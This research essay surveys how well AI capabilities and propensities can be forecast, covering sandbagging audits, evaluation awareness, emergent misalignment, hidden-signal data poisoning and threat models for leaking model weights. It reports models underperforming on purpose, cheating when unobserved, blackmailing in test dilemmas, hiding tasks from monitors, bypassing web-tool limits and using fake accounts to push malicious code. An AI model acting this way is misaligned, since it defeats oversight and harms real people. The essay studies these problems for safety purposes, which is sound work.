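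An error about whether the model tried during testing is also more harmful than an error about attempts after release. Assuming that the model attempted every puzzle can understate the risk, whereas treating every user and every copy of the model as an attacker can only overstate it. With the figures above, a developer who took 6 per cent at face value would underestimate a determined attacker's success rate by a factor of ten.

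### How models respond to different kinds of test

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell which tests to hold back on. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had investigator agents explore 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and 36 capability evaluations, which test what it can do. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. Common giveaways were environments that looked fake and tasks that looked like honeypots, or traps that tempt the model to misbehave.

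If a model clearly tries on ordinary programming tests, a developer might conclude that it also tries on tests of dangerous abilities. The note undermines that inference, which is safer when the model can't tell the two kinds of test apart. But a model that can tell them apart may not treat them differently, and the note doesn't show that any model deliberately scored low.

Work at OpenAI suggests that what a model believes a test is for can matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models had lower success rates in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective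 moved scores substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them substantially in the other.

A test score can mislead even when the model isn't hiding anything. An agent that believes the test is about finishing the job may push past a warning that the testers meant it to heed, and its score then partly reflects a misunderstanding. These were tests of safe conduct, so the result doesn't transfer directly to hacking puzzles, but it is still good evidence that testers can be wrong about what a cooperative model is trying to do.

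In a smaller experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The added line named an objective as well as identifying the environment as a test, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one environment, and describes the work as very tentative. Still, the drop from 34 to 7 per cent is large, and the effect was much smaller one release earlier.

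Anthropic's own monitoring gives a broader but less definite picture. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company uses interpretability tools to judge whether a model treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. Anthropic found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour, which could include the model trying harder.

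### Elicitation by training

Developers who can't rely on a model's cooperation can try to make it unnecessary. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works through a contest between two teams, which AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. Each of those two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more tests when the prompt contained a password, which proved it still had the ability. The other three were honest but had odd habits designed to arouse suspicion. A blue team, which didn't know the password, had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

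With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three of the other models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and up to 16 correct worked examples to train the models on. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore full performance in every sandbagging model. Detecting sandbagging remained difficult because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an inability argument doesn't require knowing whether the model was sandbagging, only what it scores once any sandbagging is gone. If an honest model's score also rises, the higher score is the better estimate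 of what an attacker could get.

This kind of fine-tuning makes premise 4 easier to defend. The training algorithm raises the probability of the correct answer regardless of what the model's output was directed at before, so the developer relies less on the model's aims and more on the strength of the training. Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a short-term measure. They also warn that their sandbagging models may have been unusually easy to unlock because the red team had directly trained them to underperform, and that a model that held back because of its own goals might resist. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

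Another of their results is a particular problem for dangerous tasks. When a model was sandbagging on one task, training it on demonstrations of a different task, where it wasn't sandbagging, didn't restore its performance on the first. A developer can easily write a correct solution to a hacking puzzle and train the model on it. But a model that tries its hardest on the puzzle might still hide the related skill in a realistic intrusion lasting weeks, and nobody may have a demonstration of such an intrusion to train it on.

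Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it depends more on the model's cooperation because it can reward only what the model produces. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models researchers had trained to resist this kind of elicitation could do so on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on unrelated ones. Because these models too were trained to resist, the finding shows that resistance is possible but not how likely it is to arise without such training.

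### The case for loss as a cross-check

Sandbagging is a shortfall from an unknown ability, so an independent estimate of that ability would be useful. Pretraining loss is a natural candidate because measuring it only requires the model to assign probabilities to the tokens of a fixed text. The model doesn't choose an answer, plan a series of actions or decide when to give up. It also can't write notes about what the test might be for, so any recognition of the test would have to happen inside the network.

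Pretraining tends to remove any general habit of predicting worse than the model could, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right token whenever the model gives it too little. Developers would also be able to see an unexpectedly high loss, because a scaling law predicts a large model's loss from those of smaller models. A model could still predict a particular test text badly, but loss depends much less on the model's cooperation than a test score does.

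The developer would then compare the new model's test score with the score its loss implies. A score far below the forecast would be a warning sign but not proof of sandbagging, because the prompt might have been poor, the model might have refused, or the developer might have removed hacking material from the training data. A low score caused by sandbagging, a poor prompt or a refusal is an unreliable guide to what an attacker could achieve. The developer therefore has a reason to investigate before knowing the cause.

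How large a gap the method can detect depends on where the model is on the curve. The invented curve used earlier, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.80, gives these forecasts if the loss could be off by 0.02 in either direction:

| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.2% |
| 1.78 | 73% | 50% to 88% |
| 1.70 | 99% | 98% to 99.8% |

At a loss of 1.70, a model that scored 80 per cent would stand out, but at 1.78, a model able to score 73 per cent could get 50 and still be within the range. So the check works best for a model whose loss already indicates high capability, and the developer of such a model shouldn't be arguing that it lacks the ability anyway. The check is much less sensitive on the steep part of the curve, where a dangerous ability is just emerging and an independent check would be most useful.

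### What the forecast takes from earlier tests

The curve that converts loss into a test score depends on models' cooperation, even though the loss itself may not. Forecasters fit the curve to the scores of earlier models, which depend on how well testers elicited those models' abilities. If every earlier model scored half of what it could have, the curve would predict half of what the next model could score. A model capable of 60 per cent would have a forecast of 30 per cent, and it would match that forecast if it also performed at half its ability. Comparing scores with forecasts can therefore reveal that a model is holding back more than its predecessors did, but not a shortfall that they all share.

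Post-training is a separate problem because it raises ability without lowering the base model's loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 18 points above GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index at almost the same loss. A forecaster who calibrated the curve on GPT-4o would have expected o3 to score about the same, so o3 could have hidden the entire improvement without falling below the forecast. Adding release date to the formula, as Ivanov does, would raise the expected score. But the coefficient for release date also comes from earlier models' test scores, and it describes average progress, which a new training method can exceed.

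Developers could reduce both problems by making the comparison closer. They could test the base model, with worked examples in the prompt, before post-training begins. If the finished model scored much lower on the same test, the drop would need an explanation. They could also use the method of Patel and colleagues, who measured how well models predict worked solutions instead of general text. If a model gives high probability to each crucial step of an expert's solution to a hacking puzzle but makes no progress when asked to solve similar puzzles, something other than missing knowledge may be responsible. Following a solution may also be easier than finding one. Nobody has published a test of this method on models that hold back.

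### Are weak models too weak to sandbag?

Deliberate sandbagging takes some skill, since a model has to recognise which tests matter, choose a lower score and produce it convincingly. If weak models can't do this, their scores are genuine, and forecasters may be able to calibrate the curve on those models and then extend it to stronger ones that might sandbag. This resembles Balesni and colleagues' argument that some models can't scheme, whatever their goals.

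There is some evidence that current models are bad at hiding deliberate underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, gave about 58 per cent of its answers as one of two lettered options when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions. A tester could notice this lopsided pattern without knowing how well the model should have done. Much stronger models have also been clumsy about concealment. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current systems still seem relatively bad at it, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

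But a model's weakness protects only against sandbagging that it works out for itself. The sandbaggers in the auditing game didn't need to plan anything, because people had trained them to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues note that developers could also train a model to sandbag by accident, for instance through a shallow attempt to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Cheng, Kwa and Parikh (2025), in *Early Results on Monitorability in QA Settings*, found that small models can learn to hide a secondary task from larger models monitoring them, although harder tasks were easier to detect.

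It is also hard to know when a model is no longer too weak to tell the tests apart. Testers could measure the component skills, such as recognising an evaluation, but a model with those skills might deliberately do badly on that test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) observes that models appear to grow more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Together with the METR note, this is enough evidence to stop presuming that the leading models are too weak to tell the tests apart.

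The remaining option is to calibrate only on older and smaller models. That works for abilities those models have to some degree. But if an ability appears only in later models, the earlier ones score near zero even when they try, and those scores don't show where the curve begins to rise. Fine-tuning weak models on the task, as Snell and colleagues did, helps find that point, and it supplies correct answers instead of relying on the models' effort. However, it predicts only a short way ahead, so a developer would have to keep adding newer models to the calibration, including some that can no longer be safely assumed to try.

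## Why loss leaves propensities undetermined, and other ways to forecast them

A developer could forecast exactly what the next model will be able to do and still not know how often it will misbehave. Pretraining loss doesn't determine this because it averages over text that is nearly all harmless, covers only text like the test text, and is measured before much of the training that shapes the model's conduct. Each of these points is open to objection, and the objections suggest better ways to forecast propensities.

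### What an average hides

An agent that lacks a password reaches a point where it can either ask the user for it or start typing a command to steal it. Call the next token critical, and suppose that one token in a million is critical. Two models make identical predictions everywhere else, but at critical tokens one gives the harmless continuation a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.1. The second model's loss on a critical token is higher by ln(0.99/0.1), or about 2.29. Its average loss is higher by

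2.29/1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000023

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ in loss by 0.028 on OpenAI's chart, about 12,000 times as much. OpenAI reports its losses to three decimal places, so it would take more than 400 of the smaller change to move the last digit by one.

The two models would behave very differently. If each job takes the agent 10,000 tokens, a critical token comes up in about 1 job in 100, or 10,000 times in a million jobs. The first model would depart from the harmless continuation about 100 of those times, and the second about 9,000. A test text of a million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing no critical token and so missing the problem altogether.

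Loss can distinguish the two models if it is measured on the right text. A developer could collect a thousand situations like the one with the password and measure the loss on the harmless continuation alone. The first model would score 0.01 and the second 2.30. The most precise forecasts of propensity so far use much the same idea. But the developer has to know which situations are critical and how often they will come up, and the average loss on ordinary code or web pages doesn't help with either.

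Better prediction can also favour harmful continuations. For example, predicting crime novels well requires predicting murders. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a particular role. If most of the stories in a model's training text show AI assistants resisting shutdown, predicting those stories better will lower the model's loss but worsen its conduct, because it will give resistance a higher probability when someone asks it to play an AI assistant.

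### Equal losses, different behaviour

Two models can also make the same predictions on the test text but behave differently elsewhere. For example, one agent might learn never to delete a user's files, and another might learn never to delete them while the user is watching. If the user is watching in every test example, the two agents make the same predictions and have the same loss.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this problem underspecification. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, but some solve the task in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. They liken AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a predicted yield. AI engineers can use scaling laws to predict the loss, but unlike chemical engineers, they don't know the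 product's properties in advance.

Training might even prefer the wrong solution when the right one has a lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make this argument with a result from Bayesian statistics. Take a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. After n training examples, the odds in favour of the simple one are roughly

ln(odds) ≈ Δλ × ln n − Δℓ × n

Δℓ is how much higher the simple solution's loss is than the aligned one's. Δλ is how much more complex the aligned solution is, on a measure that is low when the weights can shift a fair amount without raising the loss much. The complexity term outweighs the loss term until the number of examples, n, is large enough. With Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.001, the simple solution remains more probable until about 117,000 examples.

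If the two solutions differ only on the critical tokens described above, Δℓ is 0.0000023. With a complexity gap of 10 and each token treated as an example, the switch comes at about 79 million tokens, a tiny part of a modern training set. With a gap of a million, it comes at about 13 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the larger model in Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts was trained on. Nobody knows the gap for a real pair of aligned and misaligned solutions. The formula also describes ideal Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by small successive adjustments. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment with small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) in which training approached the simpler solution first and the more complex one later.

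*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides direct experimental evidence that models with equal loss can differ, though in ability rather than propensities. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models until they were close to it and then tested them on classification tasks. Accuracy kept rising when they continued training after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. Accuracy fell when the researchers added a training objective designed to spoil later performance without raising the loss.

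Flatness predicted the results where loss could not. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and the flattest models did best. Liu and colleagues also proved that the random noise in ordinary training favours flat solutions in this setting, so the training method has a bias that the loss doesn't measure.

This result is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes scored alike at equal loss, because Liu and colleagues saw the effect most clearly near the lowest possible loss, which they could reach only on simplified text. Liu and colleagues also tested mostly on the same kind of text as in training, and they measured task performance. Their work is good evidence that loss can miss differences between models, but it doesn't show how much conduct varies among real models with the same loss.

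An experiment with small language models bears more directly on how models behave. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Their interventions included rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, adding examples of refusals, and tagging harmful material. They introduced these at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, or after 60 per cent. A fourth model saw only safe text.

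The four models had similar abilities, with average scores between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent on seven benchmarks. With ordinary sampling, the base models whose interventions began at 20 or 60 per cent were the least likely to continue a harmful request, and the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely. When the researchers instead used a sampling method that drops continuations likely to lead to the harmful tag, starting the interventions at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues didn't match the models by loss, and a later start also meant fewer safety examples, so timing wasn't the only difference. Still, someone who knew only the benchmark scores couldn't have told which model was safest under either sampling method.

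The objection to this is that solutions that are possible in theory may seldom turn up in practice. Tice and colleagues cite research that found training surprisingly stable across different random starting points. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by fine-tuning a model on a narrow task that tends to make models misbehave more generally, and varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of the updates over time. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

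So propensities may vary less among models trained with the same recipe than the theory allows. That helps developers who reuse a recipe, but few do. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its mix of training text, size and training methods, and Sam and colleagues produced clear differences in behavior by changing much less.

### What later training changes

Published losses describe base models, and developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal after measuring its loss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security weakness and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to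 programming, with some answers claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The code itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. They suspect that the model picks up the apparent malicious intent of an assistant that secretly plants weaknesses, and then acts like such an assistant elsewhere. They also produced a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, which an evaluator who didn't know the trigger could easily miss.

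Even a list of numbers can have this effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a model that they had told to be evil, and the sequences often included numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a stricter version, using number sequences from a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, including 34 extra ones such as 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though a person checking them would have seen nothing wrong.

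Later training can also make a model behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did such things in 22 per cent of runs. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such data to about 1 per cent.

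The researchers got the same improvement from conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent.

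All these versions of Sonnet 4 have the same base model, so its loss can't tell the version that misbehaves in 22 per cent of runs from the one that does so in 1 per cent. (The test score can mislead as well. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate there without improving the results of separate audits.)

Pretraining still affects how a model behaves after safety training. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail largely because their safety training hadn't covered such situations, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model further on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from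 65 to 19 per cent. The effect of pretraining depends on what the text contains, however, and two bodies of text with very different stories about AI could produce the same loss.

Ability may also affect how much a given kind of training changes a model. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker recent models, compared with about 20 per cent in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. If that pattern held generally, developers could learn something about the risk of careless fine-tuning from a capability forecast. But they also cite work that found the effect in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters, using other data, so ability is at most part of the explanation.

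A forecaster who expected misbehaviour on these tests to rise with ability would have got the direction wrong for the Claude models that followed Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4 was, as expected, more prone than Sonnet 4 to misbehave in dilemmas like these. But Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more capable model, had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent. Anthropic had changed its safety training in the meantime, and the models may differ in pretraining too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause as the experiments on Sonnet 4 do. The researchers also warn that a perfect score on their tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

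### Rare behaviour in a finished model

Propensities may still be predictable. The best numerical forecasts predict how an existing model's worst behaviour will grow as more people use it. Jones and colleagues start from the probability p that a test query produces an unwanted output. The model's loss on that output is −ln p, so their method is close to the sceptic's proposal of measuring loss only where it matters.

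The forecast depends on −ln p for the worst query shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.005. −ln p then falls from 6.91 to 5.30, a factor of 0.77. Two more tenfold increases take it to 4.06 and then 3.12, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 0.044. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten worst queries in the test.

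For queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. To try the method on misaligned choices, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid being taken offline or copy its weights elsewhere.

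Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice among as many as 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no prompt in the small sample made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

They also forecast the share of prompts that would lead the model to make a misaligned choice, when no prompt in the sample had done so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. That is a large error, but a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts was typically off by a factor of more than 12,000. Most prompts are harmless and provide little information about the worst ones, so a curve that fits most prompts well can be very inaccurate for the worst.

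All these forecasts predict how often a behavior will occur, not what causes it. A developer could use them to predict how often a health assistant will choose to avoid shutdown, but wouldn't learn why. They also assume that users will send the same kind of queries as the testers did, which attackers who adapt to the model won't do. And they cover heavier use of one model, so they don't help anyone decide whether to train the next one.

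### Risky answers and computing power

A forecast for the next model would need a trend across models. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked for one in 255 base models, which they trained on three datasets using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations per model. They measured the probability that each model gave to risky answers in 154 sets of questions, which they grouped into self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction).

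As compute grew, the models gave more probability to risky answers about self-improvement, influence and self-replication. Answers associated with scheming or incorrigibility stayed about level or became less likely. On one of the three bodies of text, the probability of incorrigible answers fell by 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and on another by only 0.03. This difference between the two groups of answers appeared on all three, so scale does provide some information about propensities.

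But the effects are tiny. All the probabilities stayed between about 49 and 53 per cent, so the models barely preferred one answer to the other. Even if the steepest fall in incorrigible answers continued over another six powers of ten of compute, up to the 10²⁶ operations that most of 2026's Claude models stayed below, it would total only 2.3 percentage points. Held and colleagues didn't test whether the trends continue in larger models. They checked their forecasts for exam questions against models from other developers, with good results, but didn't do the same for the risky answers.

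These answers are also weak evidence of how a model will act. A base model that assigns 51 per cent probability to a statement in favour of gaining influence has no plan to gain any, and post-training could easily override such a slight preference. Held and colleagues suggest that scheming and incorrigibility would need some further pressure to emerge. If so, even a perfect trend in base models would not predict whatever reinforcement learning adds, just as base-model loss did not predict the abilities it added to o1 and o3.

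### Forecasting from the training text

The content of the training text has a much larger effect than compute had in that study. Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied the text about AI. In one version they removed most of it. In two others they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose the aligned option in one of these versions and the misaligned option in the other.

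They then gave the base models two-choice questions about situations such as designing a successor or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 31 per cent with most text about AI removed, 51 per cent with the documents about misaligned AIs, and 9 per cent with those about aligned AIs.

These questions covered the same scenarios as the documents, so the models might have learned little more than the answers. Tice and colleagues therefore also tested them on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. The aligned documents also worked on these questions, cutting the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while the misaligned documents made no difference. So the hypothesis correctly predicted the effect of good examples in new situations, but bad examples had only a small effect, and only on questions about the scenarios they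 covered.

Forecasting the behaviour of the finished models was harder. All the models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. A forecaster could have predicted that order from the base models. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so ranking the finished models by their base models' behaviour would have put those two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen many examples of it.

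The forecaster would also have to consider when each document appears in training. When aligned documents were included only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, the rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent, almost as low as the 13.2 per cent from documents spread throughout. A small part of the training run can therefore change a propensity, and developers could try different documents without repeating all of pretraining.

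The models trained with aligned documents lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven ability tests, so the change in conduct didn't come from a gain in ability. Tice and colleagues didn't compare models at equal loss, and they had the resources for only one run of each kind. Their models are small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan. They cite evidence that pretraining has greater effects in larger models, but nobody can yet calculate from a description of a large model's training data how often the finished model will misbehave.

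A model's internal state may give more specific warnings. Zhang and colleagues fed the test questions to models that hadn't yet been through the narrow fine-tuning and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. From these they could predict the alignment scores of individual answers after the fine-tuning and, in effect, which questions would bring out misbehaviour. A developer could use such a method to decide what to test after a planned round of training. But it applies only one round ahead, and it predicts a model's scores without identifying a goal behind them.

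### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A forecast of goals would have to establish whether a model's failures serve some end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach this question by measuring how consistent the failures are. They argue that a model with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a model that is merely a mess will go wrong in many different ways. For repeated attempts at one task they use

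error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

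They measured it on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

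Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which target to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

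Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced systems fail at long, hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They predict the kind of misbehaviour to expect, but not how often or when it will happen. The evidence for longer tasks is fairly strong because the effect appeared in every setting they tried, but it is weaker for larger models because the direction of the effect depended on the task.

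Even so, high variance is poor evidence that a model lacks a goal. Suppose a model deliberately breaks out of its isolated test environment in 1 of 10,000 attempts at the same task. If a break-out counts as 1 and normal work as 0, the bias term is 1 in 100 million and the variance is about 1 in 10,000. Its error is then 99.99 per cent incoherent, even if it planned the escape carefully. Bias doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time.

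The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry about training that rewards the wrong thing. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong objective more accurately, and as its other errors shrank, most of the remaining error would come from pursuing that objective. Their results are therefore some evidence against goals that arise by accident, but they give little reassurance about goals that developers reward by mistake.

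Loss alone doesn't determine a model's propensities, but other methods may still forecast them. The forecasts that worked best held much of the setup constant. Jones and colleagues kept the same model and source of queries, and Tice and colleagues kept the same architecture and post-training. A developer planning a new model may change all of these at once, and none of these studies forecasts a propensity across such a change. A forecast that Claude Opus 4.5 would blackmail as readily as the Claude 4 models would have been badly wrong.

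## Which safety claims need evidence about behaviour or motives

Nobody can yet reliably forecast how a new model will behave, so it helps to know which safety claims don't need such a forecast. That depends on whose motives would lead to the harm. A person might misuse a model to cause harm, a model might cause harm by accident, or it might cause harm deliberately without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk makes one of these distinctions. It covers harm caused largely by a model's own actions and excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

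Suppose an AI company uses a research agent to write training code and run experiments, about 100,000 jobs a year. The company most wants to keep the weights of an unreleased model from leaking, because anyone could then run the model without restrictions. A dishonest employee could have the agent steal the weights, the agent could expose them by mistake, or it could copy them out on its own initiative. An early version of the agent can't steal the weights even when testers order it to, but a later version succeeds in about half its attempts.

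### When a person wants the weights

The inability argument covers misuse of the early version. The company doesn't need to know how many of its employees are dishonest, because the agent wouldn't help them much.

For the later version, it has to estimate how many people would try and how much difference the agent would make:

extra thefts = people who try × (success rate with the agent − success rate without it)

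Suppose 500 employees can use the agent, 1 in 1,000 of them would try to steal the weights in a given year, and the agent raises a thief's chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent. The agent would then add 500 × 0.001 × 0.45, or about 0.23, thefts a year. A capability forecast can supply the 50 per cent figure. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a claim about propensity, but it concerns people rather than the model, and employers have long had to make similar estimates about fraud. That figure may rise as the agent becomes more capable, because someone who wouldn't risk their job for a 5 per cent chance of success might do it for a 50 per cent chance.

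The calculation assumes that the agent always obeys, so it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. If 0.23 extra thefts a year is too many, the company may want to count the agent's refusals. The misuse argument would then depend on a claim about the model's propensities, which a measured refusal rate can support if the testers behave like thieves. If the agent refuses 99 per cent of such requests and each attempt is independent, an employee who tries ten wordings has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting through. The extra thefts then fall to about 0.02 a year, rather than the 0.002 expected if the employee tried only once.

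### When nobody wants the harm

Claims about accidents need evidence about behaviour much sooner than claims about theft do. The early version of the agent can't steal the weights, but exposing them by mistake may take no skill, since one wrong setting on a shared folder could be enough. Unless the agent has no way to reach the weights, the company already needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes or exceeds its authority.

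The company can estimate how often the agent will expose the weights without a theory of the agent's goals. Suppose the agent does 100,000 jobs a year, a restriction blocks it in 2 per cent of them, it works around 1 in 50 of those restrictions, and 1 workaround in 1,000 exposes the weights. The company should expect 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.04 exposures a year. A more capable agent might misread fewer instructions but work around 1 restriction in 5, simply because it can, which would raise the expected number to 0.4.

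Real models sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, obtained data protected by an access token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and much less serious than that of the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

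Most of what Claude did in these cases takes little skill by the standards of 2026. A forecast of its abilities would have shown that it could use a URL shortener, but not whether it would stop when it reached a limit. The cases are good evidence that propensity already matters at current levels of ability. To calculate a rate from them, Anthropic would also have to count the times Claude met a restriction and respected it.

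A rate is available for an earlier incident, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a capture-the-flag puzzle on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anyone planning to run the same model on the same kind of puzzle could use the 21 per cent figure without knowing why the model exceeded the scope.

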